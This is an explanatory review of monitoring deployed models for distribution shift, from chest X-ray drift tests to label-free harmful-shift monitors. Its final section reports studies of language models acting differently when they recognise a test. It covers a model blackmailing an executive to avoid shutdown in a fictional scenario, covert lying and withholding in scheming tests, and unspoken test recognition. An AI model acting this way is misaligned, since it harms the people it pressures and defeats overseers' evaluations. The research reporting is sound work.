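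The stable AUC makes sense because COVID-19 often causes lung opacity, which the classifier had already learned to recognise. The inputs changed, but the correct label for a hazy lung may have stayed the same. The classifier was still inadequate for the new situation because it had no output for COVID-19, an omission that its AUC could not show. An average over findings can also hide changes in individual ones. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single findings were more likely to move.

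### How many images a hospital needs

Kore and colleagues also created shifts by replacing part of a random sample with patients of one kind, in steps from 5% to 50%. These tests used 4,000 reference images and 4,000 recent ones. The combined detector flagged a shift when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to replace 30% before it did.

These percentages make the difference look larger than it is. Young adults were 6% of the patients, so replacing 5% of the sample with them nearly doubled their share, to 10.7%. People over 65 were already 62%, so replacing 30% of the sample with them raised their share only to 73%. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because the methods detected extra inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than extra outpatients (19%).

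With 4,000 images, the combined detector picked up the shift when extra men replaced 40% of the sample. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when extra men replaced 50%. The detector had needed only 500 images to detect the pandemic's effect, which suggests that the pandemic changed the images far more than a large change in the share of men would.

Trillium produced about 4,000 usable images a month, so it could run the larger test monthly. A hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect enough recent images, and the cause of a shift might be gone by then.

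A simple count is much more sensitive than an image test for anything the hospital already records. If about half the patients were men, replacing 40% of the sample with men raised their share from 50% to 70%. Comparing recorded sex in two samples of only 100 patients would usually detect that change. Image tests are therefore most useful for changes that nobody records, such as a new compression setting.

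A drift alarm can also show that a hospital's accuracy checks are out of date. In a variation on an example from Kore and colleagues, a hospital tests its classifier on 90 men and 10 women every month because 90% of its patients are men. If the classifier errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, the measured error rate is 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2% until the hospital changes its sample.

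### Changes that leave every output the same

A more sensitive detector may raise more alarms about changes that don't matter. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculates its outputs as weighted sums of them, so some changes to the internal numbers cancel out. For example, if an output were a + b, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 would leave it unchanged.

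Badea and colleagues deliberately made such changes without altering any output beyond tiny rounding differences. An MMD test on the internal numbers detected the changes in all six trials, while a test on the outputs detected them in none. When they instead altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, the internal test detected 97% of the changes and the output test detected 52%.

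A change in the outputs' average probability was the best predictor of a worse Brier score, but the internal MMD was better at predicting a loss of AUC, so these results do not show that monitoring outputs is always better. The alterations were artificial, and both main classifiers fell short of the minimum accuracy set in advance. However, two more accurate networks showed the same difference between internal and output tests when the outputs stayed fixed.

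The 5% limit in a two-sample test applies only to false alarms when nothing has changed. If a software update brightens every image slightly without affecting accuracy, a sensitive test with enough images will raise an alarm almost every time. The false-alarm rate for harmful shift is then close to 100%, even though the test is working as designed. Raising an alarm only when accuracy falls requires a different kind of monitor.

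### Monitoring in radiology departments

The most detailed recent account of routine practice comes from the Mayo Clinic. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic's radiology AI team and IT staff monitor 17 algorithms that the clinic developed. These algorithms process CT, MRI and PET scans rather than chest X-rays, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week.

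Automatic alerts report technical failures every day. Each week, staff check how often each algorithm ran and compare patient characteristics and scanner settings with earlier data. A new scanner model or a value outside the previous range also triggers an alert. Once a year, staff review each algorithm with the people who use it.

Most of the problems Cook and colleagues describe were simpler than a subtle change in the images. One algorithm, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, stopped running because staff had renamed a type of MRI scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. Staff noticed that weekly runs had fallen to zero. A two-sample test on the algorithm's inputs would have had no recent inputs to compare.

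Hospitals that buy their AI tools have less access to how the tools work. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform with two commercial chest X-ray products at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain. They used past images to simulate live use. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the platform.

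The platform checked for unusual images, for changes in how often a product reported each finding, and for changes in how often radiology staff agreed with it. It tracked the findings with a cumulative sum chart, which adds up evidence from each image. Suppose a product normally reports a finding in 10% of patients of a certain age and sex, and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, to a rate of 18.2%. Each positive result adds ln(0.182 ÷ 0.1) = 0.60 to the total, and each negative result subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall at the normal rate, but if the odds double, it tends to rise until it crosses the alarm limit.

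Reported findings were mostly stable. The platform flagged a small share of images as unusual, usually ones with quality problems that staff could correct. That share is weak evidence about drift, because the platform set its threshold from the same images, using a method that would flag somewhat under 10% of them even if nothing had changed.

Agreement between staff and the AI stayed stable at one trust but rose over three months at the other. Luis and colleagues suggest that staff may have become too willing to accept the AI's answers. Staff may instead have learned when the AI was reliable, but the study didn't measure accuracy, which could have distinguished the two explanations. The researchers could report input and output monitoring for only one site because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted the other site's data too late.

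It is unclear how many hospitals do even this much. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* claims that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, but gives no count. According to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, the American College of Radiology now runs Assess-AI, which helps monitor algorithms in real use, and ARCH-AI, a quality-assurance programme.

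### Regulators and random audits

Official guidance is less specific than the research. The US Food and Drug Administration published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. Kore and colleagues cite them among the guidelines that call for evaluating a model on the patients it serves and monitoring its safety. Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers monitoring after a product reaches the market. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes putting this into practice by tracking input drift, output distributions, calibration, errors and how often doctors override the system, a list that is not in the law itself.

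Monitoring matters most when no radiologist checks the result. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper, discusses systems that would report normal X-rays by themselves. Hospitals using them could no longer find mistakes by comparing the AI's reports with a radiologist's. The paper says adverse event reports would probably not be enough, because staff seldom file them for medical devices, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images.

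Such audits need to be large. If the AI misses something important in one of every 1,000 X-rays it labels normal, radiologists must read about 3,000 of those X-rays to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. At 100 a month, that takes two and a half years.

The hospital could have more images read when a drift alarm goes off, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest which images to choose. They train a network to tell recent images from reference images, then have someone label the images it most confidently classifies as recent. In their experiments, checking the classifier on these images distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. The error rate on images selected this way can be much higher than the rate across all patients, so the hospital would still need random audits to estimate how often the classifier is wrong.

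## Monitors that detect lost accuracy without labels

Random audits measure accuracy directly, but they need correct answers, or labels, which often arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, reports that a bank typically finds out after 30 to 180 days whether a payment was fraudulent, and after 12 to 36 months whether a borrower has repaid. A lending model that becomes less accurate could therefore make bad decisions for more than a year before the bank has the labels to detect the problem.

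As with the chest X-rays, changes in the inputs can be seen immediately but are often harmless. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a highly significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice. Operators who receive an alarm for every such change will soon ignore the alarms. They need a monitor for harmful shift, meaning a change that lowers the model's accuracy by more than a stated tolerance.

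### Two worlds with the same loan applications

Suppose a bank uses the same model to approve loans in two worlds. In the first, 10% of the approved applicants default. In the second, 25% default because their rents have gone up. The application form does not ask about rent, so the forms are the same in both worlds, and the model gives the same scores and approves the same people.

A monitor that has only the forms and the scores receives the same data in both worlds. If it has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm within a year in the first world, it also has a 5% chance of raising an alarm within a year in the second, where the model is failing. Making the monitor more sensitive raises both chances equally.

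No monitor without labels can detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the inputs do not. This limit applies to anything a program can calculate from the inputs, including the model's confidence and its disagreement with other models.

Solozobov ran the experiment on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of a year's loans, without changing the applications, left all four monitoring measures exactly the same. Solozobov acknowledges that this had to happen, so the result verifies the software rather than the theory. Solozobov also suggests that disagreement between models can reveal concept shift. By the paper's own argument, this works only if the inputs change too, or if someone has retrained one of the models on newer outcomes.

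More context can sometimes help. If the monitor also received an index of local rents, its inputs would differ between the two worlds, and the concept shift would become a covariate shift that it could detect. But this works only if someone thinks to include rents. Otherwise, a monitor needs either labels or an assumption about how the world changes, and methods that use fewer labels require stronger assumptions.

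### A 5% test every day

Monitoring also means testing again and again. Suppose an operator compares each day's data with the reference data and raises an alarm if the difference would occur by chance only 5% of the time. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

A stricter daily limit of 0.17% would keep the total for the month at about 5%, but the test would then miss more real changes. The operator would also have to decide in advance how long to monitor, because a full year would need a limit of 0.014% a day.

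An operator can avoid repeated testing by testing once on a large batch, but nobody knows beforehand how much data it will take to detect a particular shift, as *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out. If the batch is too small, the test misses the shift, and the operator can't add data and test again without raising the false-alarm rate. If the batch is too large, the model keeps making errors while the data is collected.

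### A score that rarely grows large by chance

A sequential test solves this by accumulating evidence in a way that lets the operator check it at any time. One kind works like a series of bets. It is easiest to explain when labels arrive immediately, as in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025).

The engineer first measures the model's error on a set of labelled calibration cases. For each new case, the monitor calculates a p-value, which is the share of calibration cases whose error is at least as large as the new case's. A p-value of 0.1 means the new error is among the largest 10%. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of ranking to build a set of answers for a single input.

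The monitor starts with a score of 1. A gambler who expects errors to grow would bet on small p-values, for example by multiplying the score by 1.5 − p after each case. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the score by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets are fair and the score is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value.

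In a fair game, the probability that a score starting at 1 ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If a gambler could turn 1 into 100 more than 1% of the time, stopping at 100 would give an expected result above 1, which is impossible when every bet is fair. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs and however often anyone checks it.

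If a change makes every new error rank in the upper half of the calibration errors, the p-values lie between 0 and 0.5. The score typically grows by about 24% per case and reaches 100 after about 22 cases.

In quiet periods, the simple bet's score typically shrinks by about 4% per case. After 100 quiet cases it is near 0.01, and the same change would take about 42 cases to detect instead of 22. Prinster and colleagues therefore split the score across three bets, one on small p-values, one on large ones, and one on neither.

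They also use a second rule that adds up the growth since each possible starting time, so a long quiet period does less harm. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur, to an average of one in every 20,000 cases in their tests, rather than the probability that one ever occurs.

### Weighting old cases to tolerate a mild shift

A plain score of this kind reacts to any change in the errors, even an improvement. Suppose half the calibration cases are young patients, for whom the model's errors are small, and half are old patients, for whom they are large. If 90% of new patients are young, most new errors will rank in the lower half. The bet on large p-values then succeeds, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the model's errors are smaller than before.

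Prinster and colleagues correct for this by weighting the calibration cases. Each young case counts 1.8 times (0.9 ÷ 0.5) and each old one 0.2 times (0.1 ÷ 0.5), which makes every p-value equally likely again. They don't need to specify that age changed, because they estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell new inputs from earlier ones.

A second score, which uses only the inputs, determines when the weighting starts. Together, the two scores help to identify the kind of shift. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary sepsis model that uses only the patient's age:

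| Score from inputs | Weighted score from errors | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Mild covariate shift | More young adults |
| Large | Large | Covariate shift too severe to correct | Patients much older than any in the training data |
| Small | Large | Concept shift | A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children |

The diagnosis is useful because the remedies differ. After a covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, so the engineer mainly needs more examples of the new inputs. After a concept shift, the old labels may be misleading. But if the inputs and their relation to the answer change together, both scores grow and the monitor wrongly diagnoses only a covariate shift. If Groh is right that most real shifts are mixed, this mistake will be common.

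In tests on a US survey of medical spending, a harmless change in the mix of people raised an alarm with the plain score but not with the weighted one. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted score raised an alarm for the most severe changes but not for mild ones. The researchers also created concept shifts in three datasets and counted how many cases their monitor needed to detect them, compared with a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the model's average error directly. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

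| Data | Weighted score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

The weighted score was at least three times as fast, but it reacts to any change in the errors that the weights can't explain, including an improvement. The other method raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that the average error has increased. The difference in speed mostly disappeared under the weaker guarantee, with both methods needing about 155 cases for bicycle rentals.

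The method's largest limitation is that the main score needs the correct answer for every case. For loans that take three years to repay, the weighted score would detect a problem after three years and about a hundred more cases. Only the score computed from the inputs works without labels, and it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

The guarantee also requires that a new case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Successive images from a car's camera can violate this condition. The theorem as originally published omitted it, and Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory.

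### A few true labels among many predicted ones

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use labels, which may arrive immediately or after a delay, to calculate a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment. With a chosen probability, this bound holds at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. For example, if the original error is at most 6% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, an alarm means that the average error since deployment is almost certainly above 8%. The method works for every kind of shift, including pure concept shift.

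If a monitor averages the error rate since deployment, it takes longer to detect a drop in accuracy the longer the model has worked well. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 15%, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average passes 7%. The alarm comes only after another 250 cases, even if the operator knows every error. After 10,000 good cases, it takes 2,500. Restarting the monitor every month removes this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is at most 1% for each monthly monitor, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is at most 12%.

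Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels this test needs. They use a second model to predict the missing labels, then use a few true labels to correct its mistakes:

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases according to predicted labels + (true error on labelled cases − error on the same cases according to predicted labels).

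For example, a second model's predicted labels might give an error rate of 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, they give 9%, but the true rate is 14%. The predicted labels understate the error rate by 5 points on the labelled cases, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 5% = 13%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because the bracket corrects its mistakes. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. If ρ is the correlation between the true and predicted errors on individual cases, and there are n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the best use of the predictions multiplies the variance by

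1 − ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N).

With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 60%, as much as having two and a half times as many labels would. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 8%. The method uses recent data to estimate how much to rely on the predictions, so a poor second model does little harm.

Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step and allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a loose limit. In one experiment, noise in photographs gradually increased, and the average error passed the tolerance at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only the labels raised one at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels, never raised an alarm.

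In another test, a small language model received harder questions from step 200. Its average error did not pass the tolerance until step 280, because the average included the earlier, easier questions. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as a stronger second model, the alarm came at step 450. The predicted labels therefore gave a useful but modest speedup, and most of the evidence still came from the true labels.

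The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current inputs. Staff can easily meet this requirement by choosing at random which cases to check. It isn't met if the labels come from customers' complaints, or from borrowers who repaid or defaulted early, because these cases differ from the rest. A bank also never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

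### A second model that estimates the first one's errors

Amoukou and colleagues use no labels once the main model is deployed. They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict how large the main model's error will be on each input. This can be easier than the original task. For example, if the main model does badly on one group of people, the estimator only has to recognise that group.

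Their estimators were still poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors on tables of data. The method therefore uses them only to separate cases with large errors from the rest:

1. On labelled data, the engineer tries many pairs of thresholds, one for what counts as a large true error and one for what counts as a large estimated error.
2. The engineer discards every pair for which more than 20% of the flagged cases have small true errors, and keeps the pair that catches the most large errors.
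3. In use, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases and subtracts the share of false flags found on the labelled data.
4. It raises an alarm when the result, after a margin for chance, exceeds the original share of large errors plus a tolerance.

Suppose 10% of the labelled cases have large errors. The estimator correctly flags 6.5% of all cases and wrongly flags another 1.5%, for a total of 8%. If it later flags 15% of cases, the monitor subtracts the 1.5% and estimates that at least 13.5% have large errors, which is more than the original 10%.

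The calculation assumes that false flags are no more common in use than they were on the labelled data. Strictly speaking, this fails whenever a difficult group becomes more common, because the false flags within that group increase too. If the proportion of false flags among flagged cases stays the same, the 15% of cases that are flagged would consist of 2.8% false flags and 12.2% with large errors, so the alarm would still be right. Amoukou and colleagues admit that the assumption doesn't always hold exactly, but they found only small violations.

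They also propose a more sensitive version, which they used in their main experiments. It compares the 13.5% with the 6.5% of cases that the estimator had correctly flagged before. This version can raise an alarm even if large errors are no more common overall, because the estimator might just be catching more of them.

To create shifts, the researchers left most of one group, such as people above the median for some feature, out of the training data, then gradually added the group back to the data the model received in use. Across four datasets and several thousand shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Its method of using a weak estimator only to sort cases was clearly better than feeding the estimated errors directly into the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which detected 67% of harmful shifts, with 41% of alarms false.

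These shifts suited the method because each brought back a group on which the main model was likely to do badly. Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained a model for each US state to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then used each model in other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 2% of its alarms were false. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

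The applications are the same in the two worlds, so the estimator would flag the same share of applicants in both, and the monitor would miss the rise in defaults.

### Models that agree in training and disagree in use

Another sign of lost accuracy is disagreement between models that do equally well on the original data. If they agree on familiar inputs but not on new ones, the training data was not enough to determine the right answers for the new ones. At least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree, and it may be the deployed one.

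In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) turned this into a monitor called D3M. Training several large networks would take a lot of compute, so they train one whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input. They sample from that range to get many alternative sets of predictions.

Before deployment, the program takes a batch of familiar inputs, finds the alternative that differs most often from the main prediction, and records how often it differs. It repeats this with many batches to measure how much disagreement is normal. In use, the program does the same with a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in 90% of the familiar batches. For example, if the disagreement is at most 6 inputs out of 20 in 90% of the familiar batches, a new batch with 9 would trigger an alarm.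 The monitor needs no labels and no access to the training data, which helps where privacy rules restrict patients' records.

The theory assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it excludes concept shift. Even under that assumption, the link between disagreement and error is weaker than the paper implies. Its appendix gives a condition under which a rise in disagreement guarantees a rise in error. The rise in disagreement must be at least twice the sum of the models' error and the size of the shift, defined as the largest change in the probability of any event. But disagreement between the two models is one such event, so its probability can't change by more than the size of the shift. No shift can meet the condition, so the case for the method has to come from experiments.

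Nguyen and colleagues measured how often each monitor detected shifts known to reduce accuracy. BBSD checks a classifier's output probabilities, and Rabanser and colleagues found it the most sensitive check overall. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the training data and further training at every check.

| Data | Batch size | BBSD | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease at other hospitals | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
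| | 50 | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| New photographs of familiar objects | 10 | 7% | 37% | 40% |
| | 50 | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| | 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

Disagreement worked much better than the output check, especially for photographs that differ only subtly from the originals. D3M was roughly as good as Detectron and required less computation to run, but was less consistent. On the heart disease data, its detection rate with 50 patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs, so the quality of a hospital's monitor could depend on chance in training.

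The researchers also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

The limit on false alarms applies to one batch at a time. At 10% per batch, 30 independent daily batches would give at least one false alarm 96% of the time. An operator who checks every day would need a much stricter limit, or a sequential version of the test.

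### What each monitor needs and detects

| Monitor | Labels needed in use | Harmful shifts it can detect | Speed in tests | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score (Prinster and colleagues) | All | Concept shift and severe covariate shift | 116 to 190 cases | 1% over all time |
| Predicted and true labels (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 in 16 | Any that raises the average error enough | 160 to 220 steps of 16 cases after passing the tolerance | 25% over all time |
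| Error estimator (Amoukou and colleagues) | None | Those that bring more cases of a kind already known to be difficult | About 430 cases on census data | Holds over all time if false flags don't increase |
| Disagreement (Nguyen and colleagues) | None | Those that bring inputs for which the training data left the answer open | 25% to 99% detected from one batch of 10 to 50 | 10% per batch |

The speeds were measured on different data and shifts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The column on labels is a better guide to choosing one. If staff can check even one random case in 16, they can detect a concept shift, which either label-free monitor could miss. Where labels take years, the two label-free methods complement each other, because disagreement can reveal new weaknesses in addition to the old ones that the error estimator recognises.

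### From an alarm to a decision

Solozobov mainly criticizes such methods for stopping at detection. A common industry rule treats a population stability index above 0.2 as drift. The index measures how much the share of cases in each range of a feature has changed. If the share of applicants who rent rises from 50% to 70%, the index is 0.17. A value of 0.21 would trigger an alarm but would not help the bank decide whether to keep lending.

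The criticism is fair, though the researchers do suggest how to respond to an alarm. Prinster and colleagues designed their diagnosis to guide retraining. Nguyen and colleagues propose that hospital committees review the alarms and that staff respond with an audit, retraining or a trial of another model in the background. Neither group tested whether these responses lead to better decisions.

Solozobov proposes an alert that shows which measures changed, how serious the change is and what to do about it. The severity comes from a weighted count of four measures, which track changes in the applicants' features and in the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. The responses range from more manual review, through a more cautious lending policy and a committee review, to withdrawing the model.

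On the unmodified Lending Club data, this scale rated a model trained on loans from 2008 as a low concern in 2009 and 2010 and as critical in every year from 2011 to 2018, which left little room for a gradual response. Solozobov describes using one model for a decade as a stress test, and the share of loans in default did rise from 13% in 2009 to 25% in 2018. But the evaluation didn't measure the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether withdrawing the model in 2011 would have been right.

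The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be correct. Suppose a harmful shift occurs in one month out of 20, and a monitor detects 80% of these shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. It then raises a true alarm in 4% of all months and a false one in 4.75%, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct. Withdrawing the model after every alarm would usually be a mistake, and so would ignoring the alarms.

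Staff can first label a small random sample of recent cases. Suppose the model normally errs on 5% of cases and a harmful shift would raise this to 15%. In a sample of 200, staff would expect about 10 errors without a harmful shift and 30 with one. If they took 19 or more errors as evidence of a harmful shift, they would be wrong only about 1% of the time in either situation. The monitor then only has to determine when a sample is worth labeling.

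This isn't possible for loans, because nobody can know today who will repay in 2029. The bank has to act on the alarm alone, so it should prefer steps it can easily reverse, such as having staff review borderline applications or lending smaller amounts. It also needs to compare its predictions regularly with outcomes as they arrive, since a concept shift may never trigger an alarm. Solozobov recommends such audits for the same reason.

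There is very little evidence from live use. The published tests of the four methods use benchmarks and stored records, and Prinster and colleagues leave real settings such as healthcare to future work. Solozobov reports at second hand that the payment company Stripe uses disputes and other early signals as provisional labels, and that its competitor Adyen runs additional models in the background to see where their predictions differ from those of the model in use. Solozobov gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either company.

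## Language models that act differently when they take a situation for a test

Monitors for lost accuracy compare a deployed model's inputs or errors with earlier ones. The situation is harder to determine with a language model, a program that answers text with more text. The model has no separate sensor to detect whether a file belongs to a real company or whether anyone will act on its answer. Even when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools, the tools' replies normally reach it as text.

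A language model infers its context from its prompt, the text it receives. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that a prompt both specifies a task and influences which task the model infers. Researchers often call what the model infers its belief. The word means that the model's output depends on how it has classified its situation, and need not imply that the model has a mind.

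### The same question in another format

Details in a prompt that carry no information can affect a model's answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the format of the prompts for 53 tasks while keeping the questions, worked examples and correct answers the same. They changed capitalization, spacing, option numbering and the punctuation after labels such as "Passage".

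With LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, changing the prompt format changed accuracy on a single task by up to 76 percentage points. The average difference across tasks and models was about 10 points. For GPT-3.5, the median difference was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The differences remained with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions.

The prompt format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In three quarters of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of scores across plausible formats.

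Later work finds that sensitivity to prompt format has shrunk but persists. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than the less capable GPT-3.5 but still affected, and no format was best in every case. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes the sensitivity as well documented, including in models trained to follow instructions. The largest gaps that the two papers cite come from older models such as Llama 2, so 76 points is a poor guide to how much format affects a leading model of 2026.

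Some of the remaining sensitivity has little to do with understanding the question. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-following models on seven tasks, with five ways of telling them how to present the answer. Sensitivity differed sharply between the models, largely because the scoring program could not always find an answer in the output. If a model gets 80% of questions right but the program can't read a quarter of its answers, whether right or wrong, the measured accuracy is 60%. Software that relies on the answers would also fail to read some of them.

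According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the AI company Anthropic warned in November 2026 that safety test results can also change with the order of the answer options, or when an open question replaces a multiple-choice one.

### How often models recognise a test

A prompt can also reveal that the situation is a test. A language model shows evaluation awareness when it identifies its situation as a test, correctly or not. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the simplest measure of evaluation awareness is the share of runs in which this reasoning mentions a test.

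Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has seen models remark more often that they may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 1% or 2% of cases. In Apollo's study with OpenAI, published in September 2025, the share rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one experimental model, both from the same run of capabilities training. In follow-up work with Apollo in March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during such training across several kinds of test. Evaluation awareness can therefore increase even when a developer doesn't train for it.

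Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that evaluation awareness also rose in Chinese models, from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

Anthropic's latest system card, the document that accompanies a new model, uses a different measure, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal state treats the situation as a test and that this affects a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the shares of transcripts that reached this score:

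| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures can't be compared with the 20.6%, which covers remarks in the reasoning whether or not they affected anything. cheema's main complaint, a fair one, is that the card hardly estimates how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. A choice shaped by awareness could be a refusal to do harm or an extra sentence in a polite email, and the two have very different consequences for the audit.

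### Blackmail and stated beliefs

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) examined whether a model behaves differently when it says it is being tested. In one of its fictional scenarios, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was a test.

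The researchers did not assign runs to the groups, so the difference is only a correlation. A stated belief is also a self-report and may not influence what the model does. A model already reasoning towards a refusal may add the remark that the scenario looks staged as an afterthought. Or some feature of the run, such as longer reasoning, may produce both the remark and the restraint.

Whether a model says it is being tested also depends on how researchers prompt it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on scenarios of this type. Most of them hardly ever mentioned a test, and without instructions to reflect on their own thinking, even capable models never did. Silence is also weak evidence, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos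 acted as if it were being tested without mentioning this in its reasoning.

### Changing the model's reading of the situation

Researchers can check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by altering that recognition and keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo did this by editing a model's reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine alignment*, covert actions such as lying or withholding information became more common when the researchers removed remarks about a test, and rarer when they added such remarks. The remarks therefore influenced the model's behaviour.

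This casts some doubt on the study's main result, which is that OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%, after the researchers trained it to reason about a written rule against such actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that growing situational awareness may confound the result, and Hobbhahn says some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness.

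But awareness is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If training changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and o3 never acted covertly when it recognised one, it would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests to bring the rate of covert action down from 13% to 0.4%. The improvement probably came partly from the rule and partly from awareness, in unknown proportions.

Editing the reasoning can change more than the model's reading of the situation, so other experiments alter the internal numbers directly. Researchers record these numbers while the model reads test-like prompts and ordinary ones, and look for a direction v that separates the two groups. While the model works, they replace its internal state h with

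h + αv.

A positive α moves the state towards "test" and a negative one moves it away. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal representation of a test and remarks about a test do not necessarily occur together. Moving the state towards "test" still made such remarks more frequent, by an amount that varied between models. A large α can also damage a model's general performance, and the model may then misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests.

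Longterm Wiki, a weak secondary source, reports that suppressing the "test" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. This agrees with the results of editing o3's reasoning.

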